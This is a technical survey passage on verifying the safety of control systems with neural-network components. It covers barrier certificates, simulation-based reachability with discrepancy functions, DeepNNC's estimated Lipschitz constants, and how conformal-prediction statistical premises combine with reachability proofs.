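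This loop is another form of counterexample-guided synthesis. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a version in which W or B is a neural network. Training penalises violations at sampled states, and an SMT solver checks the result against the full model. The tool FOSSIL automates this for barrier and Lyapunov functions. Candidates can also come from sources other than samples. In *BarrierBench* (2025), a large language model proposes the form of the barrier and an SMT solver verifies it.

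The solver is often the bottleneck. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods for neural barriers rely on SMT solvers, whose running time can grow exponentially with network size. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) checks the barrier with bound propagation instead.

*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) keeps the SMT solver but relaxes the barrier conditions by considering several time steps together, which yielded certificates where the usual conditions gave none. It also derives the plant model from a single recorded trajectory. The proof therefore depends on the data, as the choice of candidate does, and applies to the real plant only if the derived model does.

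### Screening sampled plans

In the methods so far, one certified object serves a whole proof. A robot that replans several times a second has to certify many guesses quickly. One common form of model predictive control draws random sequences of actions, simulates each one and carries out the first few actions of the best. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* adds a guaranteed reachable set for every sequence, starting from a small box around the estimated state. The planner minimises

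task cost + C · max(0, −G),

where G is negative if the reachable set violates a safety constraint and C sets the size of the penalty. A plan whose simulated trajectory just misses an obstacle therefore scores badly if the set around it overlaps the obstacle. Because this is a penalty and not a strict filter, the planner can still choose a plan with a negative G, and that plan has no safety guarantee.

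On a robot arm pushing a T-shaped object, the planner ran about ten times a second. The sets can take less time to compute than a dense simulation. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, computing a reachable set over 100 steps took 0.20 seconds, compared with 2.25 seconds for 100,000 simulated runs. The set's position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as the sampled ones. The ranges were looser for an arm with ten joints, at 1.75 and 1.96 times the sampled widths for the position of its tip. Splitting the initial set into 512 cells reduced these ratios to 1.53 and 1.44.

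Loose sets can make the planner avoid safe plans. For a single quadrotor, the sets from the planning model had less than twice the sampled volume, even with a horizon five times longer than in the main tests. The sets for its low-level controller, which the tool analyses in continuous time, were much looser, and 42 per cent of them became infinite. Splitting reduced that share to 24 per cent.

All these sets describe the learned model of the robot's dynamics. The paper suggests adding an allowance for the model's error, estimated by conformal prediction, which would make the safety claim probabilistic.

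## Growing a simulated trajectory into a guaranteed tube

A simulated trajectory can be part of a proof if the engineer knows how fast neighbouring trajectories can move away from it. Every trajectory that starts in a ball around the simulated initial state then stays inside a tube of known radius around the simulated trajectory. If finitely many such balls cover the initial set, the tubes together contain every trajectory that starts in that set.

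### Discrepancy functions

Let ξ(x, t) be the state at time t on the trajectory that starts at x. A discrepancy function β is any function that satisfies two conditions for all states x and x′ and all times t up to the horizon:

‖ξ(x, t) − ξ(x′, t)‖ ≤ β(x, x′, t), and β(x, x′, t) → 0 as x′ → x.

The inequality bounds the distance between the trajectories. The limit guarantees that smaller balls give thinner tubes, although trajectories may still move apart over time. For example, if the plant's equation is ẋ = f(x) and f has a Lipschitz constant L, then e^(Lt)·‖x − x′‖ is a discrepancy function, though usually a very loose one.

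Duggirala, Mitra and Viswanathan (2013), in *Verification of Annotated Models from Executions*, built a verification algorithm on this definition. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Cover the initial set with balls of radius δ.
2. Simulate from the centre of each ball with a validated solver. Such a solver returns small regions that provably contain the exact trajectory, including between time steps.
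3. Enlarge each region by the largest value that β takes over the ball. The enlarged regions form the tube.
4. If the tube misses the unsafe set, remove the ball. If a simulated region from an allowed initial state lies wholly inside the unsafe set, report a violation. Otherwise cover the ball with smaller ones, reduce the simulation error and repeat.

In the one-neuron loop x⁺ = x − ReLU(x)/2 on [−1, 1], no step moves two states further apart, so |x − x′| is a discrepancy function. The limit is again 0.7. The run from 0 stays at 0, and its tube, [−1, 1], crosses the limit. With balls of radius 0.5, the run from −0.5 gives [−1, 0], which is safe, but the run from 0.5 ends at 0.25 and gives [−0.25, 0.75], which crosses the limit. Splitting that ball into two of radius 0.25 adds runs from 0.25 and 0.75, whose tubes reach no higher than 0.375 and 0.625, so the proof takes five simulations in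 total. A discrepancy function that holds only locally can be tighter. Between 0 and 1 the loop halves every distance, so the run from 0.5 gives [0, 0.5], and three simulations are enough.

The algorithm is sound because every initial state lies in some ball, and the tube for that ball contains the trajectory from that state. The algorithm removes a ball only when its tube is safe, so an empty list proves safety.

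The algorithm also terminates whenever the system is robustly safe, meaning that a gap separates the reachable set from the unsafe set. As the balls and the simulation error shrink, every state in a tube gets closer to a real trajectory, and eventually no tube reaches the unsafe set. If the system is unsafe, some trajectory enters the unsafe set. Since the algorithm assumes that this set is open, any trajectory that starts close enough to that one also enters it, and once the balls are small enough, one of their centres is that close. The algorithm may run forever only when the reachable set comes arbitrarily close to the unsafe set without entering it. C2E2, the tool that Duggirala and colleagues built, stops without an answer when the balls reach a size of 10⁻⁷.

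The algorithm needs more simulations when the gap between the reachable states and the unsafe set is small. In *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, Fan and Mitra (2015) varied the angle that a robot arm must not exceed. Proving safety took 5 simulations for a limit of 3, but 17 for a limit of 2.18 and 161 for a limit of 2.15. At 2.14 the arm is unsafe, and the algorithm needed 45 simulations to find a violation. At 2.1 the first simulation violated the limit.

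### When sensitivity is only an estimate

An earlier version of the method took the radius of the tube from derivatives. Donzé and Maler (2007), in *Systematic Simulation using Sensitivity Analysis*, compute the sensitivity matrix s(t), which contains the derivative of each state variable at time t with respect to each initial one. It starts as the identity matrix and follows the equation

ṡ(t) = J(t)·s(t),

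where J(t) is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f, along the simulated trajectory. Standard solvers can compute s alongside the trajectory. For a ball of radius ε, the estimated radius of the tube is ‖s(t)‖·ε.

This radius is exact if the dynamics are affine (linear plus a term that doesn't depend on the state), even if the coefficients change with time. In a test with 50 state variables, two of them with uncertain initial values, one trajectory was enough to prove that the first variable stays below 2.6. With a limit of 2.5, the algorithm found a violation after 63 trajectories.

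For other smooth systems, the error is at most Mε² for some constant M, but the method doesn't determine M. The error can be large. For example, if ẋ = x², the trajectory from 0 stays at 0 and its sensitivity is always 1, so the estimated tube for starts between −0.1 and 0.1 keeps its radius of 0.1. But the trajectory from 0.1 reaches 0.2 after five seconds and goes to infinity at ten. For an initial radius of 0.01, the estimate is much better, since the true radius after five seconds is about 0.0105.

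Donzé and Maler used such estimates to argue that two oscillator circuits never leave a certain set of states. They sampled the initial set so finely that ε² was negligible compared with the size of the reachable set, but they state that the argument isn't a formal proof without a value for M.

### From supplied bounds to computed ones

Duggirala and colleagues closed this gap by asking the engineer to supply a discrepancy function with the model, much as programmers annotate loops to help software verifiers. The function must bound the distance between trajectories, not just approximate it. Mitra (2014) notes in *Proving Abstractions of Dynamical Systems through Numerical Simulations* that, for linear systems, solving a Lyapunov-like equation gives one automatically. For nonlinear systems, the engineer may have to find one in the literature or derive it by hand.

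On a six-variable frequency estimator, C2E2 proved safety in 3.68 seconds with 84 simulations. Two tools that propagate sets, Flow* and Ariadne, took 48.63 and 763.32 seconds. C2E2's time doesn't include finding the discrepancy function, which for this example came from an earlier paper.

The choice of function matters a great deal. In a test on a damped electrical circuit, with

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −2x₁ − 2x₂,

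the Lipschitz bound led to 70 simulations and a tighter bound to ten. Ten balls were just enough to cover the initial set, so the tighter bound needed no refinement at all.

The Lipschitz constant is loose because it measures how fast f can change in any direction, whether the change pushes two trajectories apart or pulls them together. The matrix measure, also called the logarithmic norm, keeps this distinction. For a matrix A it is

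μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h → 0 from above,

and it can be negative. With the Euclidean norm, μ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2. With the maximum norm, it is the largest row total when each diagonal entry keeps its sign and the other entries count by size. If the measure of the Jacobian is at most c throughout a convex region that contains the trajectories, the distance between any two of them grows at most by a factor of e^(ct). The equation ẋ = −x has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but a measure of −1, so the Lipschitz bound grows by a factor of e every second while the true distance shrinks by the same factor. Maidens and Arcak (2015), in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems Using Matrix Measures*, use measures to build guaranteed tubes around simulated trajectories and also to bound the accumulated simulation error, but the user still has to supply the bound on the measure.

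Fan and Mitra automated this step too. For each time step, their algorithm uses a Lipschitz constant to compute a coarse region that must contain the tube during that step. It finds the Euclidean measure of the Jacobian at the region's centre, adds an allowance for how much the Jacobian varies over the region, and enlarges or shrinks the tube at the resulting rate. Because this rate has to hold only near one run for one short step, it is usually much tighter than a single rate for the whole state space.

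The measure still depends on the coordinates, so the algorithm can switch to coordinates in which the Jacobian is nearly a combination of pure growth, decay and rotation. Translating distances back to the original coordinates introduces a constant factor. The table shows how much each of the three bounds allows the initial distance between two trajectories to grow in the circuit.

| Bound | Rate | Factor after 1.2 seconds | Factor after 10 seconds |
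|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 2.92 | 33 | 4,800,000,000,000 |
| Matrix measure | 0.118 | 1.15 | 3.3 |
| Matrix measure, new coordinates | −1 | 0.79 | 0.00012 |

Fan and Mitra tested the algorithm with and without the change of coordinates over ten seconds, with a 30-minute computation limit.

| System | State variables | Simulations, original coordinates | Simulations, new coordinates | Seconds, new coordinates | Seconds, Flow* |
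|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 61 | 9 | 0.38 | 11.2 |
| Lorenz attractor | 3 | 3,105 | 570 | 14.0 | 53.4 |
| Robot arm | 4 | 1,159 | 81 | 4.66 | 169 |
| Frequency estimator | 6 | 753 | 185 | 13.2 | 258 |
| Helicopter | 28 | timed out | 585 | 67.7 | timed out |

The Lorenz result is less impressive than it looks. The system is chaotic, so tubes around its trajectories widen quickly, but the limit was 10,000 on a variable that stays within about 20 of zero with the usual parameters. Very wide tubes were therefore good enough.

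These results also fall slightly short of proofs. The theory requires a validated solver, and C2E2 used one, but Fan and Mitra's prototype took the error tolerance of Matlab's ordinary solver as its bound on the simulation error. A solver uses this tolerance to choose its step size but doesn't guarantee that the error stays within it. The user also has to supply formulas for the Jacobian and for the largest variation of its entries. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (Fan, Qi and Mitra, 2017) describes DryVR, a tool for when the equations are unavailable. It fits a discrepancy function to simulated runs, so its bound is statistical.

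Later work looked for better ways to measure distance. *Simulation-based reachability analysis for nonlinear systems using componentwise contraction properties* (2017) searches for a weighted norm with a prescribed contraction rate. It can adjust the weights as the tube moves through the state space to keep the tube from growing.

### How many simulations a proof needs

Suppose the initial set is a box with sides of 1, distances in the maximum norm can grow by a factor of e^(μT) over the horizon T, and the proof needs tubes with a radius of at most 0.1. Balls in this norm are boxes, and their initial radius can be at most 0.1·e^(−μT). With μ = 1 and T = 3, the growth factor is 20.1 and the largest initial radius is 0.00498. Each small box is twice as wide as its radius, so each axis needs 1/0.00996 = 100.4 boxes, rounded up to 101. That makes 10,201 simulations for two uncertain variables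 and about 10¹² for six. At a thousand simulations per second, the six-variable case would take more than 30 years.

Donzé and Maler explain that a regular grid of cell centres is already optimal in the maximum norm, so no other arrangement of equal balls can reduce these numbers.

In a contracting system with μ = −1, one simulation from the centre of the box is enough if the tube has to be thin only at the end, because the tube's radius shrinks from 0.5 to 0.025. If the tube has to be thin from the beginning, the initial balls can't be wider than 0.2, so each axis needs five cells. This requires 25 simulations for two variables and 15,625 for six, however long the horizon is.

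The algorithm does better than a uniform grid when most trajectories from the initial set stay far from the unsafe set, because it refines only the balls whose tubes touch the unsafe set. Its advantage shrinks as the initial set grows. On a seven-variable model of a fixed-wing drone, Fan and Mitra needed one simulation for an initial set of diameter 20 but 257 for a diameter of 40 and 24,001 for a diameter of 50.

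The exponent in the calculation is the number of uncertain initial variables, which can be much smaller than the number of state variables. This probably explains why the 28-variable helicopter took only 585 runs. Halving a cell along k axes replaces it with 2ᵏ smaller ones, so three rounds of halving along three axes would take 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 runs. Halving all 28 axes even once would have taken more than 268 million.

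### What a neural controller changes

The growth rate has to describe the closed loop, because the controller can turn an unstable plant into a contracting system, or the reverse. Separate bounds on the controller and the plant lose this effect. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, prove that a loop with a Lipschitz plant and a Lipschitz network is itself Lipschitz. Over one sampling period τ, during which the controller holds its command, distances grow at most by a factor of

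(1 + L_u·L_π·τ)·e^(L_x·τ),

where L_x and L_u bound the plant's response to changes in the state and the command, and L_π is the network's Lipschitz constant. The bound for N periods is this factor to the power of N.

A controller that reads x every 0.1 seconds and outputs −10x stabilizes the unstable plant ẋ = x + u. In the exact solution, each period multiplies the state by e^0.1 − 10(e^0.1 − 1), or 0.053, so the loop contracts very quickly. But the formula, with L_x = L_u = 1 and L_π = 10, gives a growth factor of 2.21 per period. After 20 periods, the bound on the distance between two trajectories is 7.7 million times its initial value. The formula misses the contraction because the Lipschitz constants measure the strength of the controller's reaction but not its direction, which here opposes the error.

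A better bound uses the derivative of the whole loop over one period, which in this example is 1.105 + 0.105·π′(x), where π′ is the slope of the controller. For a ReLU network, interval arithmetic can bound that slope on any cell. A neuron has slope 0 or 1 if its input stays on one side of zero, and a slope in [0, 1] otherwise. If the controller has two neurons and computes 10·ReLU(−x) − 10·ReLU(x), its slope on a cell of positive states is exactly −10, and the analysis gives the true factor of 0.053. On a cell that contains zero, the analysis treats the two neurons' slopes as independent, so it bounds π′ only to [−20, 0] and allows distances to grow by up to 10.5 per cent per period. For several state variables, the same calculation gives a matrix of intervals, whose norm or measure bounds the growth.

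The kinks of ReLU also affect the older methods. Fan and Mitra's allowance for variation assumes that the Jacobian changes continuously, but it jumps at a kink, so the analysis has to cover every linear piece the region might touch. The error bound for first-order sensitivity requires a smooth f, and with a kink, smaller balls may no longer help. In the one-neuron loop, suppose a ball has radius ε and centre ε/2. The slope at the centre is 1/2, so the estimated radius after one step is ε/2. But the left end of the ball stays at −ε/2 while the centre moves to ε/4, so the true radius is 3ε/4, and the estimate is a third too small however small ε is.

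### Is DeepNNC's constant proved or estimated?

DeepNNC, the tool of Zhang, Ruan and Xu, treats the closed loop as a function that a simulator can evaluate. To find the range of a state variable at a chosen time, it searches for the variable's minimum and maximum over the initial set. Suppose two neighbouring runs start a distance w apart and end with the values F₁ and F₂. If K is a valid Lipschitz constant, the variable cannot fall below

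(F₁ + F₂)/2 − K·w/2

for any start between them. DeepNNC repeatedly simulates a new run inside the interval with the lowest such bound, and stops when that bound is within a tolerance of the lowest value found. This is branch and bound, with a Lipschitz constant in place of bound propagation. Since DeepNNC analyses each time directly from the initial set, its errors don't accumulate from step to step. For several initial variables it nests the searches, so the number of runs multiplies with each variable.

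The proof that the loop is Lipschitz shows that a valid K exists, but DeepNNC estimates K from simulations instead of using the value from the proof. It multiplies the steepest slope between neighbouring simulated points by a safety factor r greater than 1. A more refined version estimates a separate constant for each interval. Both versions approach a valid constant as the samples become dense, but DeepNNC stops after finitely many runs, so it may miss a steep stretch between two samples.

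The function |x| on [−1, 1], which two ReLU neurons can compute exactly, shows the problem. DeepNNC's search starts by evaluating the two endpoints, where the value is 1. The slope between them is 0, so the estimated constant is 0 for every r. The lower bound is then 1, equal to the lowest value found, and the search stops, although the true minimum is 0. An implementation could avoid this case by starting with more points, but the search could still miss another function's minimum between those points.

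The paper's soundness theorem states that DeepNNC returns a valid over-approximation even if it is interrupted. This holds only if the constant DeepNNC uses is large enough, which it doesn't check. So although the result looks like a proof, the samples are only evidence that it is valid. They also don't justify giving a probability of that, because DeepNNC chooses them adaptively and assumes nothing about how often steep stretches occur.

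This matters when comparing speeds, because Sherlock, Verisig 2.0 and ReachNN* (a faster version of ReachNN) compute guaranteed bounds on the controller's output or on the error of a polynomial that replaces it. DeepNNC took between 0.42 and 3.69 seconds on six benchmarks with four types of controller, and was on average 37 times as fast as Sherlock, 56 times as fast as Verisig 2.0 and 768 times as fast as ReachNN*. Its sets were also smaller. Compared with Verisig 2.0, their area was 4 to 10 per cent less on two of the benchmarks and 63 and 77 per cent less on two others. All the states in a separate search with 1,000 simulations fell inside DeepNNC's sets, which is reassuring, but sampling can't guarantee that the sets contain every reachable state.

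DeepNNC's result for an aircraft model with 12 state variables doesn't have this weakness. The computed set lay outside the required range and contained the simulated runs used to compute it, so any of those runs is a counterexample to the requirement, up to numerical error.

A proved constant would make DeepNNC's results sound, but it could make the method impractical. For the contracting loop above, the formula gives K = 7.7 million after 20 periods. If neighbouring runs end with the same value, they must start no more than 2.6 billionths apart to give a bound within 0.01 of that value. The interval derivative of the whole loop would give a much smaller constant that is still guaranteed, but computing it requires the network's weights, whereas DeepNNC's main attraction is that it needs only a simulator.

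### Sensitivity as a way to steer simulations

Approximate sensitivity can help an engineer who doesn't need a guaranteed tube find a run that reaches a particular state. *NExG* (Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, 2022) trains a neural network to predict inverse sensitivity, the change in the initial state that would move the state at time t by a given amount. To reach a target, NExG simulates a run, measures how far it ends from the target and uses the network to predict how to change the initial state. It moves the initial state part of the way, then simulates again and repeats. If the predictions are exact and each correction halves the remaining distance, seven corrections reduce the distance to less than a hundredth of its original value.

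An earlier tool, NeuralExplorer, works similarly but often stops making progress near the target. Its prediction error doesn't fall to zero as the required change gets smaller, so the error can exceed the change when the target is close. NExG's network predicts only the direction of a small change, which is easier to learn. The algorithm then sets the step size from the remaining distance.

Goyal and colleagues prove that the method converges to a neighbourhood of the target if the relative prediction error is smaller than η₁/η₂, where η₁ and η₂ are the smallest and largest factors by which the system can multiply the distance between two trajectories. If distances can grow tenfold in one direction and shrink to a tenth in another, the error must stay below 1 per cent. On 20 benchmarks with up to six state variables, the mean relative error was between 4.2 and 17 per cent. Even if the error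 never exceeded 4.2 per cent, the theorem would cover only systems in which η₂ is less than about 24 times η₁. The theorem also assumes that the search may use any initial state, but in practice NExG must stay inside the initial set.

As with a fitted surrogate, poor predictions can make NExG run extra simulations but can't produce a false witness. Goyal and colleagues report that NExG found violations in significantly fewer iterations than S-TaLiRo, a widely used falsification tool.

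## Joining a proof to a statistical premise

DeepNNC's adaptively chosen runs support neither a proof nor a stated probability. An engineer who draws samples at random and decides in advance how to use them can show that a premise, such as a limit on a sensor's error, holds with a known probability. A sound computation can prove that the premise implies safety.

### The combined argument

Let A be the premise, for example "the sensor error stays within b for the whole run". Suppose the samples show that A holds with probability at least 1 − α, and reachability analysis proves that every run satisfying A is safe. Then

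P(safe) ≥ P(A) ≥ 1 − α,

because the safe runs include all the runs that satisfy A.

Suppose the controller of the one-neuron loop reads x + v instead of x, where v is the sensor error, so x⁺ = x − ReLU(x + v)/2. If |v| ≤ b ≤ 1, the largest possible x⁺ is 0.5 + b/2, which occurs at x = 1 with v = −b. The loop therefore stays within its limit of 0.7 for any b up to 0.4. If the error is at most 0.3 in size on at least 95 per cent of runs, x⁺ is at most 0.65 on at least 95 per cent of runs. The share of safe runs may be higher, because a large error is often harmless. For example, an error of −0.5 at x = 0 does not change x⁺.

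Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, prove the same result for a run of T steps. Their system is

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), y(k) = g(x(k)) + v(k), u(k) = h(y(k)),

where y is the estimate that a neural network computes from camera or laser data, g(x) is the correct value, v is the network's error and h is the controller. The premise is that |v(k)| ≤ H(x(k)) at every step, where the limit H may vary with the state. A reachability tool computes sets X₁, …, X_T that allow for every error within H.

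Every run starts in X₀. If x(k) lies in X_k and the error at step k is within its limit, then x(k+1) lies in X_{k+1}, because the tool accounted for every such state and error when it computed X_{k+1}. A run can therefore leave the sets only after an error exceeds its limit, which happens in at most a fraction α of runs. The proof holds even if the errors within a run depend on each other and on the state.

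The reachability step still covers every initial state in X₀ and every sequence of errors within the limits, but the conclusion is weaker than that of an ordinary proof. An ordinary proof shows that the run is safe from every initial state, whereas the combined argument shows that the run is safe with probability at least 1 − α if the initial state and the errors come from the sampled distribution. In one test, Geng and colleagues draw a car's initial position uniformly from an interval, so the final probability applies to that uniform distribution, which they chose for the experiment.

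### Ranking recorded errors

Conformal prediction is one way to obtain the premise. The engineer gives each recorded run a single score, such as the largest error at any step. The recorded runs and the future run must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this requirement.

With n recorded runs and one future run, the future score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. The probability that it is no larger than the k-th smallest recorded score is therefore at least k/(n + 1). To reach 1 − α, the engineer takes

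k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 19 runs and α = 0.05, the rank k is 19, so the bound is the largest recorded error. With 18 runs, k is still 19, but there are only 18 recorded errors, so the only valid bound is infinite.

### Several bounds at once

A premise often consists of several limits, for example one for each region of the state space. By the union bound, the probability that at least one limit fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities. Geng and colleagues give region i its own error rate αᵢ and make the rates add up to α.

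Splitting α = 0.05 evenly over ten regions leaves 0.005 for each. A finite bound for a region then requires 0.995(n + 1) ≤ n, where n is the number of runs used to compute it, so n must be at least 199. Geng and colleagues compute each region's bound only from the runs that visit it. If one run in five reaches the rarest region, they need about 1,000 runs. But a run that never enters a region can't exceed that region's bound, so an engineer could instead count that run with a score of zero there, and 199 runs in total would be enough.

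Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, note that bounding n state variables separately at K time steps leaves each bound an error rate of only α/(nK), where α is the total allowed. They avoid this by using one score per run, the largest weighted error over all variables and steps.

| Premise, at 95 per cent overall | Error rate per bound | Fewest runs for a finite bound |
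|---|---|---|
| One score per run | 0.05 | 19 |
| Ten regions | 0.005 | 199 per region |
| 90 time steps | 0.00056 | 1,799 |
| Six variables at 50 steps | 0.00017 | 5,999 |

These are minimum numbers, and at the minimum each bound equals the largest recorded error, so one unusual run can make it very loose.

The union bound also overestimates the chance of breaking a limit when the same runs break several, because it counts each of those runs more than once. On a model racing car, Geng and colleagues aimed for all the limits to hold on 95 per cent of runs, and they held on 96.6 to 97.7 per cent of test runs.

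### Coverage and confidence

The 95 per cent from conformal prediction is an average over both future runs and the recorded runs used to set the bound. The bound's coverage, the share of future runs for which it holds, varies from one set of recorded runs to another. An engineer has only one set, so the coverage may be below 95 per cent.

If the scores have no ties, the coverage of the k-th smallest of n independent scores follows the distribution Beta(k, n + 1 − k), whatever the distribution of the errors. For 199 runs and α = 0.05, k is 190 and the distribution is Beta(190, 10), with mean 0.95. Its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2) (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024), so the standard deviation is about 0.015. About 46 per cent of 199-run samples give a bound with coverage below 95 per cent, and about 4 per cent give one below 92 per cent. *Conformal Prediction via Transported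 Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the usual conformal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, not the lower tail, which determines how often an engineer gets a sample whose bound has low coverage.

This variation probably explains why some of Geng and colleagues' bounds for the simulated car had a test coverage of 94.7 per cent, slightly below the target. They set the bounds from 1,500 runs and measured the coverage on 2,000. Either step alone can easily change the measured coverage by half a percentage point.

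To limit the chance of low coverage, the engineer also states a confidence, the probability that the recorded sample gives at least the stated coverage. The statistician Samuel Wilks worked out such limits in 1941. The largest of n independent scores has coverage below q with probability qⁿ. For 95 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence, 0.95ⁿ must be at most 0.05, which requires 59 runs. The same formula gave the 299 violation-free runs needed for a 1 per cent limit on the violation probability. *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026) states the general problem, which includes intervals between two ranked values. An interval from the smallest to the largest signed error needs 93 runs for the same guarantee.

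With 199 runs, the engineer can keep the target of 95 per cent coverage and choose a higher rank. The 194th smallest score gives 93.6 per cent confidence and the 195th gives 97.3 per cent, so the engineer needs the 195th for at least 95 per cent confidence. No rank gives exactly 95 per cent. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) describes this as a major limitation of Wilks's method because it makes the limits wider than necessary, especially for small samples.

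Adding a confidence requirement increases the number of runs that the union bound needs. If ten regions must each have 99.5 per cent coverage, and all ten statements must hold together with 95 per cent confidence, each statement needs 99.5 per cent confidence. That takes 1,058 runs per region instead of 199.

Coverage and confidence can be merged into one probability, with some loss of precision. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, shows that coverage 1 − ε with confidence 1 − δ implies an average coverage of at least (1 − ε)(1 − δ). If coverage and confidence are both 95 per cent, this lower bound is 90.25 per cent. But the largest of 59 scores has an average coverage of 59/60, or 98.3 per cent, which the merged figure greatly understates.

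### When an adversary picks the initial state

A controller that always fails from 5 per cent of the initial states and never from the others is safe on 95 per cent of random runs. An adversary who knows the bad states can make it fail every time by starting it in one of them. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes marginal coverage, which is an average over inputs, from conditional coverage, which must hold at each input. Only conditional coverage would help against this adversary.

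A quadrotor test in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* shows how much a statistical bound can differ from a proof of safety. A million random simulations contained seven collisions, which puts the collision probability at no more than about 13 in a million, with 95 per cent confidence. That is a strong result for random starts and disturbances, but someone who can choose them could cause a collision by repeating any one of the seven runs. The sound reachable set overlapped the obstacle, so the analysis correctly gave no proof that every case was safe.

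No general statistical repair exists. Hulsman notes that, when the quantity to predict is a number, finite prediction sets can't guarantee coverage at every input without further assumptions. The errors could be enormous at a single input that the samples miss. If the sensor error has the same distribution wherever the run starts and whatever states it visits, a limit that holds on 95 per cent of runs also holds on 95 per cent of runs from each initial state. The combined claim then covers every initial state, provided that the adversary picks the state before the errors occur. Camera errors rarely have the same distribution everywhere, since they depend on what the camera sees. When they don't, the engineer needs a guaranteed bound on the error in every state.

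The difference between average and conditional coverage also affects the formula in Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*. They learn a model of an unknown plant and use conformal prediction to bound its error, which gives a tube around each predicted run. They then test N random initial states and count how many have a tube that avoids all unsafe states. If the share of such states is r, their lower bound on the probability of a safe run is

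(r − s)(1 − α)(1 − δ),

where s = √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) allows for sampling error.

Multiplying by 1 − α is valid if, from every fixed initial state, the true run stays in its tube with probability at least 1 − α. Their theorem assumes this, but their conformal bounds guarantee it only on average over random initial states. The runs that leave their tubes could all start from states whose tubes looked safe, so an average guarantee supports only the bound r − s − α.

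The factor 1 − δ causes a separate problem. If the N states are unrepresentative, r may be far too high, and reducing the result by 5 per cent doesn't correct the error. The bound should omit this factor and hold with confidence 1 − δ.

Ma and colleagues use α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and N = 2,000, so s is 0.03. If half of the tubes are safe, their formula gives 40 per cent and the corrected formula, r − s − α, gives 37 per cent. If all the tubes are safe, the results are 83 and 87 per cent respectively, so the published formula can give a result that is too high or too low. The corrected figures are still based on a tube coverage of exactly 90 per cent. With 900 calibration runs, the coverage is at least 88.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Using 88.3 per cent instead reduces the 87 per cent result to 85 per cent, with an overall confidence of 90 per cent.

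### When conditions change after calibration

If rain is more common in use than in the recorded runs, the error limit may fail more often than calculated. How much more often depends on how the distribution of conditions in use may differ from that in the recorded runs.

One measure of difference is the total variation distance τ, the largest change in the probability of any event. A limit that fails with probability α under the old distribution fails with probability at most α + τ under the new one. To keep the new failure probability within 5 per cent when τ = 0.03, the engineer calibrates at α = 0.02, which requires at least 49 runs instead of 19. Hashemi and colleagues use this approach for a wider family of distances. They also point out that, under total variation, no finite limit can be guaranteed if τ is as large as the error rate the engineer can accept, because a shift of that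 size could give 5 per cent of runs arbitrarily large errors.

The user has to supply τ, and simulated runs can't show how far reality differs from the simulator. If the user underestimates τ, the error won't be visible in the calculation. Recording new runs under the new conditions, when practical, avoids having to guess τ.

If the change is known, the engineer can reweight the old runs. Suppose it rained in 20 per cent of the recorded runs and will rain in 60 per cent of future ones. The engineer gives each rainy run a weight of 3 and each dry run a weight of 0.5, then takes the bound from the weighted ranking. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies the coverage that such a weighted bound achieves for a given set of recorded runs. Reweighting works only if the distribution of errors in each kind of weather stays the same and only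 the proportions of rainy and dry runs change. It can't help with snow if no recorded run had any.

Retuning the controller after calibration can cause a shift, because the system then visits different states and the network receives different images. Geng and colleagues record their runs with the same controller they later verify. An engineer who changes the controller has to record new runs.

Geng and colleagues also describe one of their tests as a distribution shift. They train a network on clear images and run it on blurred ones, but the blur is present both in the runs used to set the error bounds and in the runs used to test them. The test therefore shows that the method can bound a network's errors outside its training conditions, but not that a bound still holds if conditions change after calibration.

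### When the same runs choose and calibrate a bound

An optimiser that chooses regions to make the bounds tight can draw a small region around the few recorded runs with large errors. The bounds elsewhere then look good, but future large errors may fall just outside that region. The ranking argument no longer applies, because the recorded runs influenced the choice of score but the future run did not.

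The usual fix is to split the data. For the simulated car, Geng and colleagues used 500 runs to choose the regions and another 1,500 to set the bounds. Ma and colleagues used 100 runs to choose the weights for the time steps and 900 to set the bounds.

The case is subtler when the number of observed violations determines α. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares two ways of using fresh runs to assess an estimated reachable set. In conformal prediction, the engineer fixes α in advance and the data determine the size of the set. In the holdout method, the engineer fixes the set in advance, counts how many fresh runs leave it, and computes the highest violation probability compatible with that count. Letting the data determine both the set and α requires a correction.

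Dietrich and colleagues find this error in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023). Lin and Bansal test a neural network's set of supposedly safe initial states for three cars that must not collide. They simulate trajectories from 3,684,118 of these states, find 731 violations and use that count to set the level of a conformal guarantee.

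A valid repair is to make a separate statement for each possible number of violations, from 0 to n, and divide the permitted chance of error by n + 1. Dietrich and colleagues measured how much this raises the upper limit on the violation probability for a chaotic oscillator, allowing a one-in-a-billion chance of error. With 1,500 fresh runs, the limit averaged 2.80 per cent, compared with 2.26 per cent for the holdout method. With 15,000 runs, the limits were 0.84 and 0.73 per cent.

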